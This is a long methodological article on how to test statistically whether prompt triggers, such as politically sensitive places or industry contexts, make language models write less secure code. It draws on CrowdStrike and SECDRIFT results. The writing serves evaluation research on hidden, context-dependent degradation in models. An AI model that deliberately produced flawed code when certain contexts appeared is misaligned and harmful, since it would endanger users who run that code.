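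Tasks at 0% have the opposite problem, a floor that prevents any improvement. Six of the nine *SECDRIFT* tasks had no alerts under any condition. But the true flaw rate can be near its ceiling even when the flag rate is zero. One of the six tasks invited cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. When the researchers read 15 of these programs, they found that 14 were vulnerable. A trigger could hardly have raised that rate, and the analyzers would not have detected an increase.

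The simplest remedy is to run a pilot and choose tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The main experiment then needs fresh baseline outputs. If the researcher reuses the pilot outputs as the baseline, tasks that were selected partly by luck will seem to change when they return to their usual success rates.

### Severity scores and flaw counts

Another remedy is to measure the outcome on a finer scale, because a program that is already flawed can become more dangerous without changing its yes-or-no label. For example, if "vulnerable" means a score of at least 4 on CrowdStrike's five-point severity scale, a trigger that moves programs from 4 to 5 raises the average score but leaves the flaw rate unchanged.

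Averaging the scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. This is hard to justify when the first step separates two kinds of good code and the second separates a serious flaw from a critical one. A safer summary is the probability that a test program scores worse than a baseline program for the same task, because it uses only the order of the scores.

AI judges may also be less consistent when they give ratings. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items with two wordings of the instructions. Rewording changed the verdicts most on the only task with a five-point scale, rating the coherence of a summary, where the effect was about three times the next largest. It remained the largest after the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, so the difficulty of judging coherence probably explains part of it. The severity of a security flaw could be easier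 or harder to judge than coherence. CrowdStrike reports its judge's accuracy only for identifying vulnerable code, which doesn't show whether the judge can tell a 4 from a 5.

Flaw counts have no upper limit, but they depend on how the scanner labels its findings. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, had ten models write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts, using both an ordinary system prompt and one that stressed security. For Mistral-7B with the ordinary system prompt, CodeQL's results show five findings under each of four labels for unsafe file paths. These are almost certainly the same five findings, so adding the counts for the four labels would give 20 flaws instead of five.

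The total number of flaws can also fall while the code becomes more dangerous. With the security prompt, code from Microsoft's phi3 ignored error codes from functions 10 times instead of 40. But it copied data without checking the size in six places instead of one, and attackers have long used that flaw to take over programs. Any total depends on how heavily unsafe copies are weighted relative to ignored error codes.

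Longer programs also have more room for flaws. In *SECDRIFT*, the industry prompts produced programs 15% to 45% longer than the baseline prompts did, depending on the model. Dividing the flaw count by the number of lines doesn't solve this, because a model could then improve its score by adding harmless lines. Severity scores and flaw counts are therefore useful as secondary outcomes, alongside the share of programs with at least one serious flaw.

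### How one dataset gave two answers

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran obtained two results that seem to conflict. The first is the 2.7-point gap between the baseline and industry prompts in the pooled data, which was not significant (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.24). The p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels "baseline" and "industry" among all 2,194 programs and seeing how often chance produces a gap at least that large.

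They also fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each task its own starting level and estimates one odds ratio for the change within tasks. The ratio was 0.38 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.51), which suggests a large and clear effect.

The pooled comparison estimates a marginal effect, meaning the change in the overall rate for this mix of tasks. The regression estimates a within-task effect. The odds ratios for these two effects can differ even if every task has the same odds ratio. Suppose two tasks have flaw rates of 90% and 10%. An odds ratio of 0.38 lowers the first rate to 77% and the second to 4%. The average falls from 50% to 41%, which is a marginal odds ratio of 0.69. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the marginal difference is the average of the differences within tasks.

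The individual *SECDRIFT* tasks show what happened:

| Task | Baseline | Industry | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load saved data | 100% | 88.3% | −11.7 | 0 |
| Read files | 16% | 1.4% | −14.6 | 0.07 |
| Process files with system commands | 16% | 19.5% | +3.5 | 1.27 |
| Six other tasks | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |

The nine differences average −2.5 points, close to the pooled −2.7, so on this scale the two analyses differ mainly in their uncertainty. Fisher's test treats the very large variation between tasks as noise, although each task appeared under both conditions. Comparing each task with itself removes that noise and roughly halves the standard error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. The single odds ratio of 0.38 doesn't describe any of the tasks well.

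The six tasks without alerts also cause a problem called separation. If an ordinary logistic regression gives each task its own level, the best fit for a task with no flagged programs is a log-odds of minus infinity, so the software either fails to converge or reports a huge estimate with a huge standard error. A mixed-effects model avoids this by assuming that the task levels follow a normal distribution, but that is a strong assumption when six of the nine tasks are at zero and one is at or near 100%.

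In the first of two checks, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used Firth's method, which adds a small penalty to keep estimates finite. For a single two-by-two table, this is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each count. The task of loading saved data had 25 flagged programs and no unflagged ones at baseline, and the published rates imply about 181 flagged and 24 unflagged with the industry prompts. The ordinary odds ratio is therefore zero, while Firth's method gives (181.5/24.5) / (25.5/0.5) = 0.15. Across all tasks, Firth's method gave an odds ratio of 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

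The second check, a stratified permutation test, shuffled the condition labels only among programs for the same task, so tasks without alerts didn't affect the result. After 50,000 shuffles, the p-value was 0.044. Shuffling without regard to task gave 0.24 again. Both checks still support a within-task effect, but much more weakly than the mixed-effects model did. That model's interval is probably narrow because it was fitted with variational Bayes, an approximation that tends to understate uncertainty.

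The overall gap seems to come from a change within two tasks, probably because the industry prompts had altered the requests. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call the gap a "composition artifact" of the two tasks, but the mix of tasks was nearly the same under both conditions, so a change in the mix can't have produced it.

The estimand can cover only these nine tasks or a larger set of similar tasks. The p-value of 0.044 applies only to the nine. Testing whether the result extends to the larger set means treating the nine as a sample from it, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a p-value of about 0.25, because the effect varied so much from task to task.

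### Why refusals break the comparison

DeepSeek-R1 often failed to produce code in both experiments. It refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests that mentioned Falun Gong. In *SECDRIFT*, 78% of its answers were empty with the baseline prompts and 56% with the industry prompts.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran treat the empty answers as refusals to write code, but in some cases the model may have run out of tokens while reasoning. The empty answers took slightly longer than the others (a median of 13.4 seconds against 11.4), which would fit that explanation. The cause matters because a researcher can recover a truncated answer by raising the token limit.

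All the flag rates published in *SECDRIFT* cover only the programs the models produced. DeepSeek-R1 supplied 4% of the programs in the baseline condition and 8% in the industry condition, and its code rarely set off an alert. Its larger share of the industry programs by itself made the industry prompts look a little safer. Without DeepSeek-R1, the rates are 14.7% for baseline and 12.3% for industry, so the gap shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.4.

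The distortion can be much larger. Suppose that half of the tasks are risky, with a flaw rate of 30%, and half are simple, with a rate of 10%, so the overall rate is 20%. A trigger makes the model refuse 80% of the risky requests and 10% of the simple ones, or 45% overall, but doesn't affect the code it writes. Out of 100 requests, 10 risky and 45 simple programs remain, with an expected total of 7.5 flaws, or a flaw rate of 13.6%. The trigger therefore seems to improve security by 6.4 percentage points, even though the remaining programs are no safer than before.

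Running the same tasks under both conditions makes the conditions comparable, as random assignment does in a trial. Dropping the refusals destroys this comparability, because the remaining programs answer different sets of requests. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment that saves weak patients. The survivors in the treated group are then weaker on average than those in the control group, which makes the treatment look worse than it is. The two groups of survivors are different populations, and *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that comparing them need not give the causal effect in either.

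### Working through a 45% refusal rate

Suppose that a researcher sends 1,000 requests under each condition. At baseline the model answers all of them, and 200 programs are flawed. Under the test condition it refuses 450 and writes 550 programs, of which 132 (24%) are flawed. The same data support very different answers:

| Quantity | Baseline | Test | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate among programs produced | 20% | 24% | +4.0 |
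| Composite: model delivers flawed code | 20% | 13.2% | −6.8 |
| Composite: model delivers no sound code | 20% | 58.2% | +38.2 |
| Flaw rate if the model had answered everything | 20% | 13.2% to 58.2% | −6.8 to +38.2 |
| Flaw rate among prompts answered under both conditions | 0% to 36.4% | 24% | −12.4 to +24.0 |

A composite outcome keeps all 1,000 requests in each group, so the comparison remains fair, but it mixes two effects. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains this weakness for trials that combine survival with another outcome. Almost all of the 38.2-point rise comes from refusals. Refusals and insecure programs also harm users differently, because a user notices a refusal at once but may run an insecure program for years. Reporting three separate shares avoids putting these harms on one scale. The test condition produces 41.8% sound programs, 13.2% flawed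 programs and 45% refusals, against 80%, 20% and 0% at baseline.

Worst-case bounds give the range of possible flaw rates if the model had answered everything. The lower bound assumes that all 450 missing programs would have been sound, and the upper bound assumes that all would have been flawed. The bounds have the same values as the two composites, but here they are limits on one unknown quantity. The gap between them always equals the refusal rate, which is 45 percentage points in this case.

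A tipping-point analysis makes them easier to interpret. The trigger raises the flaw rate if more than 15.1% of the missing programs would have been flawed, since (132 + 0.151 × 450) / 1,000 is 20%. A reader who thinks the refused requests were at least as risky as the average request would conclude that the trigger made the code worse.

The last row covers only prompts that the model would answer under both conditions, of which there are 550 in this example. All the test programs belong to this group, so its flaw rate under the test condition is 24%. At baseline, the group's 550 programs are mixed with 450 others, and the data don't show which are which. If all 200 flawed baseline programs belong to the group, its baseline rate is 200/550, or 36.4%. If none do, the rate is zero. The effect therefore lies between −12.4 and +24 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

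Fewer refusals would narrow these bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reanalyzes a trial of mechanical ventilation in which survival differed by 10 points between the groups. The bounds on the effect for patients who would survive either treatment were 16 points wide. With flaw rates of 20% and 24% among the programs produced, the direction of the effect is certain only if the model refuses fewer than a sixth of the test requests.

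If the model also refuses some baseline requests, the calculation needs another assumption, monotonicity, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes as a requirement that the treatment affect everyone's participation in the same direction. Here, that would mean the trigger could cause refusals but never prevent them. This assumption may not hold, since adding an industry context made empty answers from DeepSeek-R1 less common in *SECDRIFT*.

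In Shahid and colleagues' study, Llama2-7B wrote code for 83 of the 84 prompts with the ordinary system prompt, and CodeQL flagged eight programs. With the security prompt, it wrote only 62 programs, and CodeQL flagged three. The flag rate among the programs produced fell from 9.6% to 4.8%, but 22 programs were missing under the security prompt, including at least five for tasks that invited memory read or write errors. Worst-case bounds for the change in flag rate across all 84 prompts run from −7.1 to +20.2 percentage points. These bounds are too narrow because CodeQL could not analyze programs that failed to compile.

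Unlike in a clinical trial, a researcher testing a language model can narrow the bounds by running each task many times under both conditions and comparing the flaw rates task by task. In the earlier example, this would correctly show no effect, because the flaw rate is 30% under both conditions for the risky tasks and 10% under both for the simple ones. The result excludes tasks that the model always refuses.

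The method assumes that, within a task, the runs that end in refusal would have produced code of ordinary quality. Statisticians call this assumption principal ignorability, and it can't be confirmed from the finished programs alone. Because DeepSeek-R1 tends to plan before it refuses, researchers could partly check the assumption by comparing the security of plans that ended in refusal with that of plans for the same task that led to a program.

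## How many tasks and repeats a small effect needs

To detect a small effect, a researcher must decide how many tasks to write, how many times to run each one and how to divide the runs among the conditions.

### The sample-size formula

A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. Reaching 80% requires a true difference another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Writing the standard error for n independent outputs per condition and solving for n gives

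n = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, this is 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082², or about 410. The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Flaw rates | Difference (points) | Independent outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 19% vs 27.2% (no context vs control system in Tibet) | 8.2 | 410 |
| 22.8% vs 27.2% (control system with no place vs in Tibet) | 4.4 | 1,520 |
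| 19% vs 22% | 3.0 | 2,840 |

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per configuration. If those answers were independent, the experiment had 59% power to detect the 8.2-point difference and 21% power to detect the 4.4-point one. Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Here, a true difference of 4.4 points would reach significance only if chance raised the observed difference to at least 7.6 points.

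### Why repeats of one task are not independent

CrowdStrike ran each task five times. If a model always hard-codes the password on one task and never does so on another, the four repeats of each task add no information.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), has two parts. The between-task part is the variance of the tasks' own flaw rates, and the within-task part is the average variation between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-task share of the total. With m outputs per task, the variance of the estimated flaw rate is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

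design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of outputs by this factor gives the effective sample size. For 250 outputs from 50 tasks, that is 179 if ρ is 0.1 and 83 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, it is 50, the number of tasks.

In *SECDRIFT*, about three quarters of the variance in the baseline flags was between tasks, because the analyzers flagged every program for one task and none for six others. With about 26 programs per task, the design effect is around 20, so the 235 baseline programs are about as informative as 12 independent ones for estimates about similar tasks in general.

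*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI evaluation. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for that grouping tripled the standard error. Coding tasks can also resemble each other, as when two of them involve building a login form. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a statistical model that groups similar prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their text.

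### When more tasks beat more repeats

With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated flaw rate is

(between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n.

Repeats reduce only the within-task variance. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Running each task twice cuts the total variance by a third, and more repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total. Doubling the number of tasks instead uses the same number of outputs but halves the variance.

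For a fixed number of outputs, it is therefore best to run as many tasks as possible once each. Repeats become worthwhile when tasks are expensive to write and check. The most economical number of runs is then

K = √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (within-task variance / between-task variance)].

If a task costs 50 times as much as a run, Miller's variances give K = √(50 × 2) = 10.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero makes the model always right on questions it usually gets right and always wrong on those it usually gets wrong. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, which repeats cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the behavior under study.

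### Running both conditions on the same tasks

A task that is hard at baseline is usually hard under the test condition too. If both conditions use the same tasks, the researcher can subtract one flaw rate from the other for each task, which removes the differences in difficulty. The paired standard error is

standard deviation of the task differences / √n.

The remaining variance comes from chance variation between runs and from differences in the size of the trigger's effect between tasks. Suppose that the total variance in each condition is 0.16, split evenly between and within tasks, and that the trigger's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. For 50 tasks with five runs per condition, the standard errors are:

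| Design or assumption | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 6.2 |
| All outputs treated as independent | 3.6 |
| Same tasks in both conditions | 2.9 |

Treating outputs as independent can therefore make the standard error too small or too large, depending on the design. CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks for every prompt, so a paired analysis of its 4.4-point difference might give a narrower interval than the −3 to 12 points calculated earlier. That analysis would require the results for each task.

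With the same assumptions, detecting a four-point effect with 80% power takes:

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 | 1,668 |
| 5 | 206 | 2,060 |
| 10 | 128 | 2,560 |
| 20 | 88 | 3,520 |

With fewer than about 49 tasks, no number of repeats would be enough, because the effect itself varies too much from task to task.

These figures come from Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons. Miller's example gives 969 questions for detecting a three-point difference between two models, but it reduces the variance by a third when a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores should halve it. The corrected figure is about 727 questions.

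McNemar's test is the standard paired test when each task has one output per condition. Take the invented experiment from the start, in which 120 of 500 programs were flawed under the test condition and 100 at baseline, and suppose that both conditions used the same 500 tasks:

| | Flawed at baseline | Sound at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed under test | 70 | 50 |
| Sound under test | 30 | 350 |

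The 420 tasks with the same result under both conditions don't show the direction of the effect. The other 80 split 50 to 30, when they should split about evenly if the trigger had no effect. McNemar's test statistic is (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.24, which gives a p-value of about 0.025, compared with 0.13 from the unpaired analysis of the same totals. The paired 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. McNemar's test isn't valid if the researcher enters several pairs from the same task as though they were independent, so an experiment with repeats should use the paired standard error instead.

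### Disagreements over small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are nearly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The normal formula also gives a standard error of zero when every result is the same, as in *SECDRIFT*, where all 25 programs were flagged.

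In simulations with grouped questions, Miller's correction still gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. This comparison favors the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumes. But in further simulations where the data did not match their assumptions, the Bayesian methods generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

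In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) agrees that common methods fail in small samples but recommends a different replacement for paired yes-or-no data, the Bonett–Price interval. It adds one imaginary task to each of the two cells of McNemar's table that count disagreements, then applies the usual formula. Arawjo found that it controlled false positives better than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were too narrow for paired yes-or-no data even with 100 items. Arawjo has not yet published a validation of methods for repeated runs.

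This dispute matters more for results on a single type of flaw than for the overall effect. An experiment that can detect a four-point shift will usually have a few hundred tasks, but perhaps only 20 of them will involve, say, cryptography.

Hierarchical models can handle tasks, repeats and types of flaw together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend them for evaluations with little data. If a model writes flawed code in two of five runs on one task but in 20% of runs overall, a hierarchical model estimates the task's flaw rate as between 20% and 40%. This adjustment, called partial pooling, reduces the influence of lucky and unlucky runs. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a test of AI agents,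 the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Such statistical models depend on their assumptions, though, as the overconfident regression in *SECDRIFT* showed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also favor them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, but ask researchers to state first whether a result concerns only the questions in the benchmark or a wider population of similar questions. In *New Report*, a summary of that work, the US standards agency NIST gives an example in which some pairs of AI models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

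More tasks can't remove every kind of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied rankings of models that work through scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. A model's rank often depended on the scaffold, and few scaffolds were available. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of a trigger can limit precision in the same way. If the effect of mentioning Tibet has a standard deviation of two points across wordings, an experiment with one wording has a standard error of at least two points, however many tasks it includes. Using four wordings lowers that minimum to one point.

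### Sharing one baseline among many conditions

When k test conditions share one baseline, every comparison includes the baseline's error, so extra baseline outputs improve all k comparisons at once. With n outputs per test condition and n₀ at baseline, the variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/n + 1/n₀, and the total cost is kn + n₀ outputs. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

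n₀ = √k × n.

CrowdStrike tested 120 configurations with added context and one without, and collected 250 answers for each. If the flaw rate is 20% and the answers are independent, each comparison with the no-context prompt has a standard error of 3.6 points. Using about 230 answers for each context and 2,530 for the baseline would have reduced this to 2.7 points without additional requests. Comparing many contexts also requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the sample size needed for each comparison.

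If all conditions use the same tasks, the extra baseline outputs should come from more runs of those tasks. With 20 triggers and five runs per task for each trigger, the baseline needs about 22 runs per task. The extra runs also guard against a lucky baseline run, which may be why all 18 personas looked worse for Gemini.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Testing after every batch of outputs and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14%.

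A sequential test lets the researcher check the results at any time without this problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one to find out whether an update has changed a model. It treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the old and new models differ:

1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1.
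2. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a bet. The betting score is 1 plus the network's value for the old model's answer minus its value for the new model's answer.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by the betting score.
4. The test reports a change if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

If the models behave the same way, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 5% chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value, however often the researcher checks the results.

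Richter and colleagues tested the method on models they had retrained to remove safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes in the toxicity of Llama 3's answers. When they compared a model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

The same method can compare two versions of a prompt given to one model. For yes-or-no labels, the bet could multiply the wealth by 1.25 when only the test program is flawed and by 0.75 when only the baseline program is flawed. With the rates in the McNemar example (10% and 6% of tasks), the wealth would reach 20 after about 600 tasks on average, only slightly fewer than the 620 or so that an ordinary one-sided test needs for 80% power. If the trigger adds eight points instead of four, a larger bet can reach the threshold after about 180 tasks. These figures assume the best possible bets, but the neural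 network has to learn its bets from the data. Each pair should come from a new task, because repeating an unusually affected task could increase the wealth even if the average effect is zero.

Richter and colleagues also added a tolerance, ε, so that the test ignores small changes. They divide each betting score by exp(ε), so the gambler must win by more than a tolerated change would allow. This greatly weakens the test for small shifts in a flaw rate. In the four-point example, the wealth grows by only about 0.5% per task, while a tolerance of one point reduces it by nearly 1%. The wealth would therefore shrink, although the true change is four times the tolerance. For a fixed bet of 25%, dividing by 1 + 0.25 × 0.01 is enough, because a one-point change could multiply the wealth by at most that much per task on average.

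The auditing test can also miss a change that affects very few prompts. To detect conditional degradation, the researcher has to put the suspected trigger in the prompts.

Later methods for stopping early have aimed at precise estimates rather than a fixed false-positive rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the intervals reach a width chosen in advance, and reporting a difference only if the intervals don't overlap. This overlap rule is strict, because two independent 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the p-value for the difference is about 0.006. Comparing the intervals separately also loses the benefit of pairing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops repeating a task once the results are consistent, and skips the remaining tasks once the overall estimate is precise enough. Consistency can be misleading after only a few runs, since a task with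 a 10% flaw rate yields five sound programs in a row 59% of the time.

### Supporting a claim of no degradation

Showing that a trigger does no important harm requires a different test, in which the null hypothesis is that it does. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses an equivalence margin, the smallest change that would matter. Equivalence then requires two one-sided tests, one to reject a rise as large as the margin and the other to reject a fall that large. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

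A non-inferiority test checks only that the trigger doesn't make the code worse by more than the margin, while an equivalence test also checks that it doesn't make the code better by more than the margin. Non-inferiority suits most claims about conditional degradation, because an improvement is no reason for concern. With a baseline of 19%, a margin of three points and no true effect, 80% power requires about 2,110 independent outputs per condition for non-inferiority and 2,930 for equivalence. If the trigger actually adds one point, which is small enough to be harmless, the non-inferiority test needs about 4,850 per condition, because the true effect is then only two points below the margin.

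Luettgau and colleagues suggest that fully overlapping intervals support equivalence. Without an equivalence margin, imprecise experiments meet this rule more easily, because wider intervals are more likely to overlap. Luettgau and colleagues also present conventional tests as unable to support equivalence. This is true of an ordinary significance test, but two one-sided tests can support it.

### What the *SECDRIFT* result rules out

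Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran argue that low power alone does not explain why none of their eight sectors differed significantly from the baseline. With about 240 programs per sector and a correction for eight comparisons, they calculate that the experiment had 80% power to detect an effect of h = 0.33. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions as

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

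They translate this into about nine points, which is correct only for a fall. From the baseline of 14.0%, an h of 0.33 corresponds to a fall of 9 points or a rise of 13. If a sector had raised the flag rate by eight points, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so the lack of a significant result doesn't rule out such a rise.

Confidence intervals give a more direct answer because they use the observed rates. The nuclear sector had the highest rate, which was still 0.6 points below the baseline. If we treat the programs as independent and correct for eight comparisons, the interval for that difference runs from −9.2 to 8.0 points, which just includes a rise of eight points.

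Combining all eight sectors gives a much tighter interval, which depends on how the analysis treats the nine tasks:

| Treatment of the nine tasks | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, with all programs independent | −2.7 | −7.3 to 2.0 |
| Paired, for these nine tasks only | −2.5 | −4.9 to −0.1 |
| Paired, as a sample of similar tasks | −2.5 | −7.3 to 2.2 |

Ignoring which task each result came from happens to give almost the same interval as treating the tasks as a sample. If the two conditions had used different tasks, the standard error would have been about 15 points instead of 2.1. The interval for these nine tasks alone is slightly too narrow because the formula treats the task with 25 flags out of 25 as having no uncertainty. Correcting for that could easily widen the interval enough to include zero.

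With a margin of three points, the pooled result passes a non-inferiority test because the 90% interval for similar tasks, −6.4 to 1.3, has an upper end below three. It fails the equivalence test because the interval includes falls of more than three points. But Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran did not set a margin in advance, and the industry prompts changed the tasks as well as the context. Scorer errors could also have hidden a real difference.

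The vocabulary-only prompts, which kept the tasks the same, had a flag rate 0.8 points below the baseline, with a 90% interval from −4.7 to 3.1 if the programs are independent. The upper end narrowly exceeds the same three-point margin. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small baseline sample. A baseline sample as large as the vocabulary-only one would have cut the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.1, but repeating the same nine tasks would have added little evidence about other tasks.

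## Testing many triggers without being misled by chance

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. Researchers usually test several triggers because they don't know in advance which words a model reacts to, and each added test raises the chance of at least one false positive. Gupta and colleagues compared 18 personas with a neutral prompt and estimated this chance at about 60% for 18 tests (1 − 0.95¹⁸, assuming independent tests).

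That 60% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Suppose a researcher reports 20 triggers. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% gives at least a 95% chance that all 20 are real, while keeping the false discovery rate at 5% means that about one of them is likely to be false. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, so it finds more real triggers. When no trigger has any effect, the two rates are equal, because every positive result is then false.

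### Five corrections applied to six p-values

Suppose that a researcher compares six triggers with one baseline and gets these (invented) p-values:

| Trigger | p-value | Holm and Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.038 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
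| F | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five of the six are significant. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0083 here, and only A's p-value is below it. The method makes no assumptions about how the tests are related. The shares of the 0.05 can also be unequal. A researcher who already strongly suspects one trigger can give it, say, 0.03 and divide the rest among the others, as long as they set the shares in the plan before collecting the data.

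Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each significant result, from 0.05/6 to 0.05/5 and so on. A meets its threshold of 0.0083 and B meets 0.0100. C does not meet 0.0125, so the procedure stops and D is not significant, even though its p-value is below its own threshold. Holm's procedure requires no more assumptions than Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

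Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. F fails at 0.05 and E at 0.025, but D passes at 0.0167, so the procedure declares D and every trigger with a smaller p-value significant. That gives four significant triggers, including C, where Holm's procedure stopped. Hochberg's procedure has more power, but according to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, it can fail to control the family-wise error rate when the tests are negatively correlated. It does control the rate for independent tests and usually for positively correlated ones.

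Comparisons with a shared baseline are positively correlated, since an unusually good baseline run makes every trigger look worse. Dunnett's test uses this correlation to set a slightly lower threshold than Bonferroni. If the baseline has as many outputs as each condition, the correlation between any two comparisons is about 0.5, and the largest of six differences exceeds 2.57 standard errors only 5% of the time when no trigger has an effect. The corresponding p-value threshold is 0.0102, so A and B pass. Bonferroni requires 2.64 standard errors, so the gain is small here, and it shrinks further if the baseline is larger than the other conditions.

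The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Here the largest is E's, at 0.038 against a threshold of 0.0417, so A to E are all significant. The procedure is valid for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation.

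Resampling can account for correlations that no formula describes well. The researcher shuffles the condition labels among the outputs for each task, recalculates all six p-values, records the smallest, and repeats this thousands of times. A trigger is significant if its original p-value is below the 5th percentile of those minimums. This method accounts for the correlations caused by both the shared baseline and the shared tasks, but it needs a reasonably large sample.

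### Testing in a planned order

Another option is a fixed-sequence procedure, in which the researcher orders the tests in advance, starting with the most important question. Each test is run at the full 0.05 level, and testing stops at the first non-significant result. In an FDA example, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001. The second result doesn't count as significant because the first test failed, though it would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction. Fixed sequences therefore suit researchers who can predict which trigger has the largest effect.

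Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of tests. A researcher might first test whether two sensitive places raise the overall flaw rate, and then which types of flaw account for the increase. Under serial gatekeeping, both places must show an effect before the researcher can test the types of flaw. Under parallel gatekeeping, only one place must show an effect, but less of the 5% may remain for the second group. For example, if each place gets 2.5% and only Tibet shows an effect, the tests of flaw types share Tibet's 2.5%.

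The FDA still listed this guidance as final in July 2026. Newer drafts cover trials that test many treatments at once and trials that change their design partway through.

### CrowdStrike's 121 configurations

CrowdStrike calls the effects of mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet statistically significant, but it publishes no tests, p-values or confidence intervals. In a rough check with 250 independent answers per configuration, the difference between 19% with no context and 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet has a p-value of about 0.03. Against the 22.8% that press reports gave for a control system with no place named, the p-value is about 0.26.

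At the 5% level, comparing each of the 120 configurations with added context to the one without would give six false positives on average, three of them increases. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. At that threshold, a configuration would need a flaw rate of nearly 33% to differ significantly from 19%, so the Tibet result falls well short.

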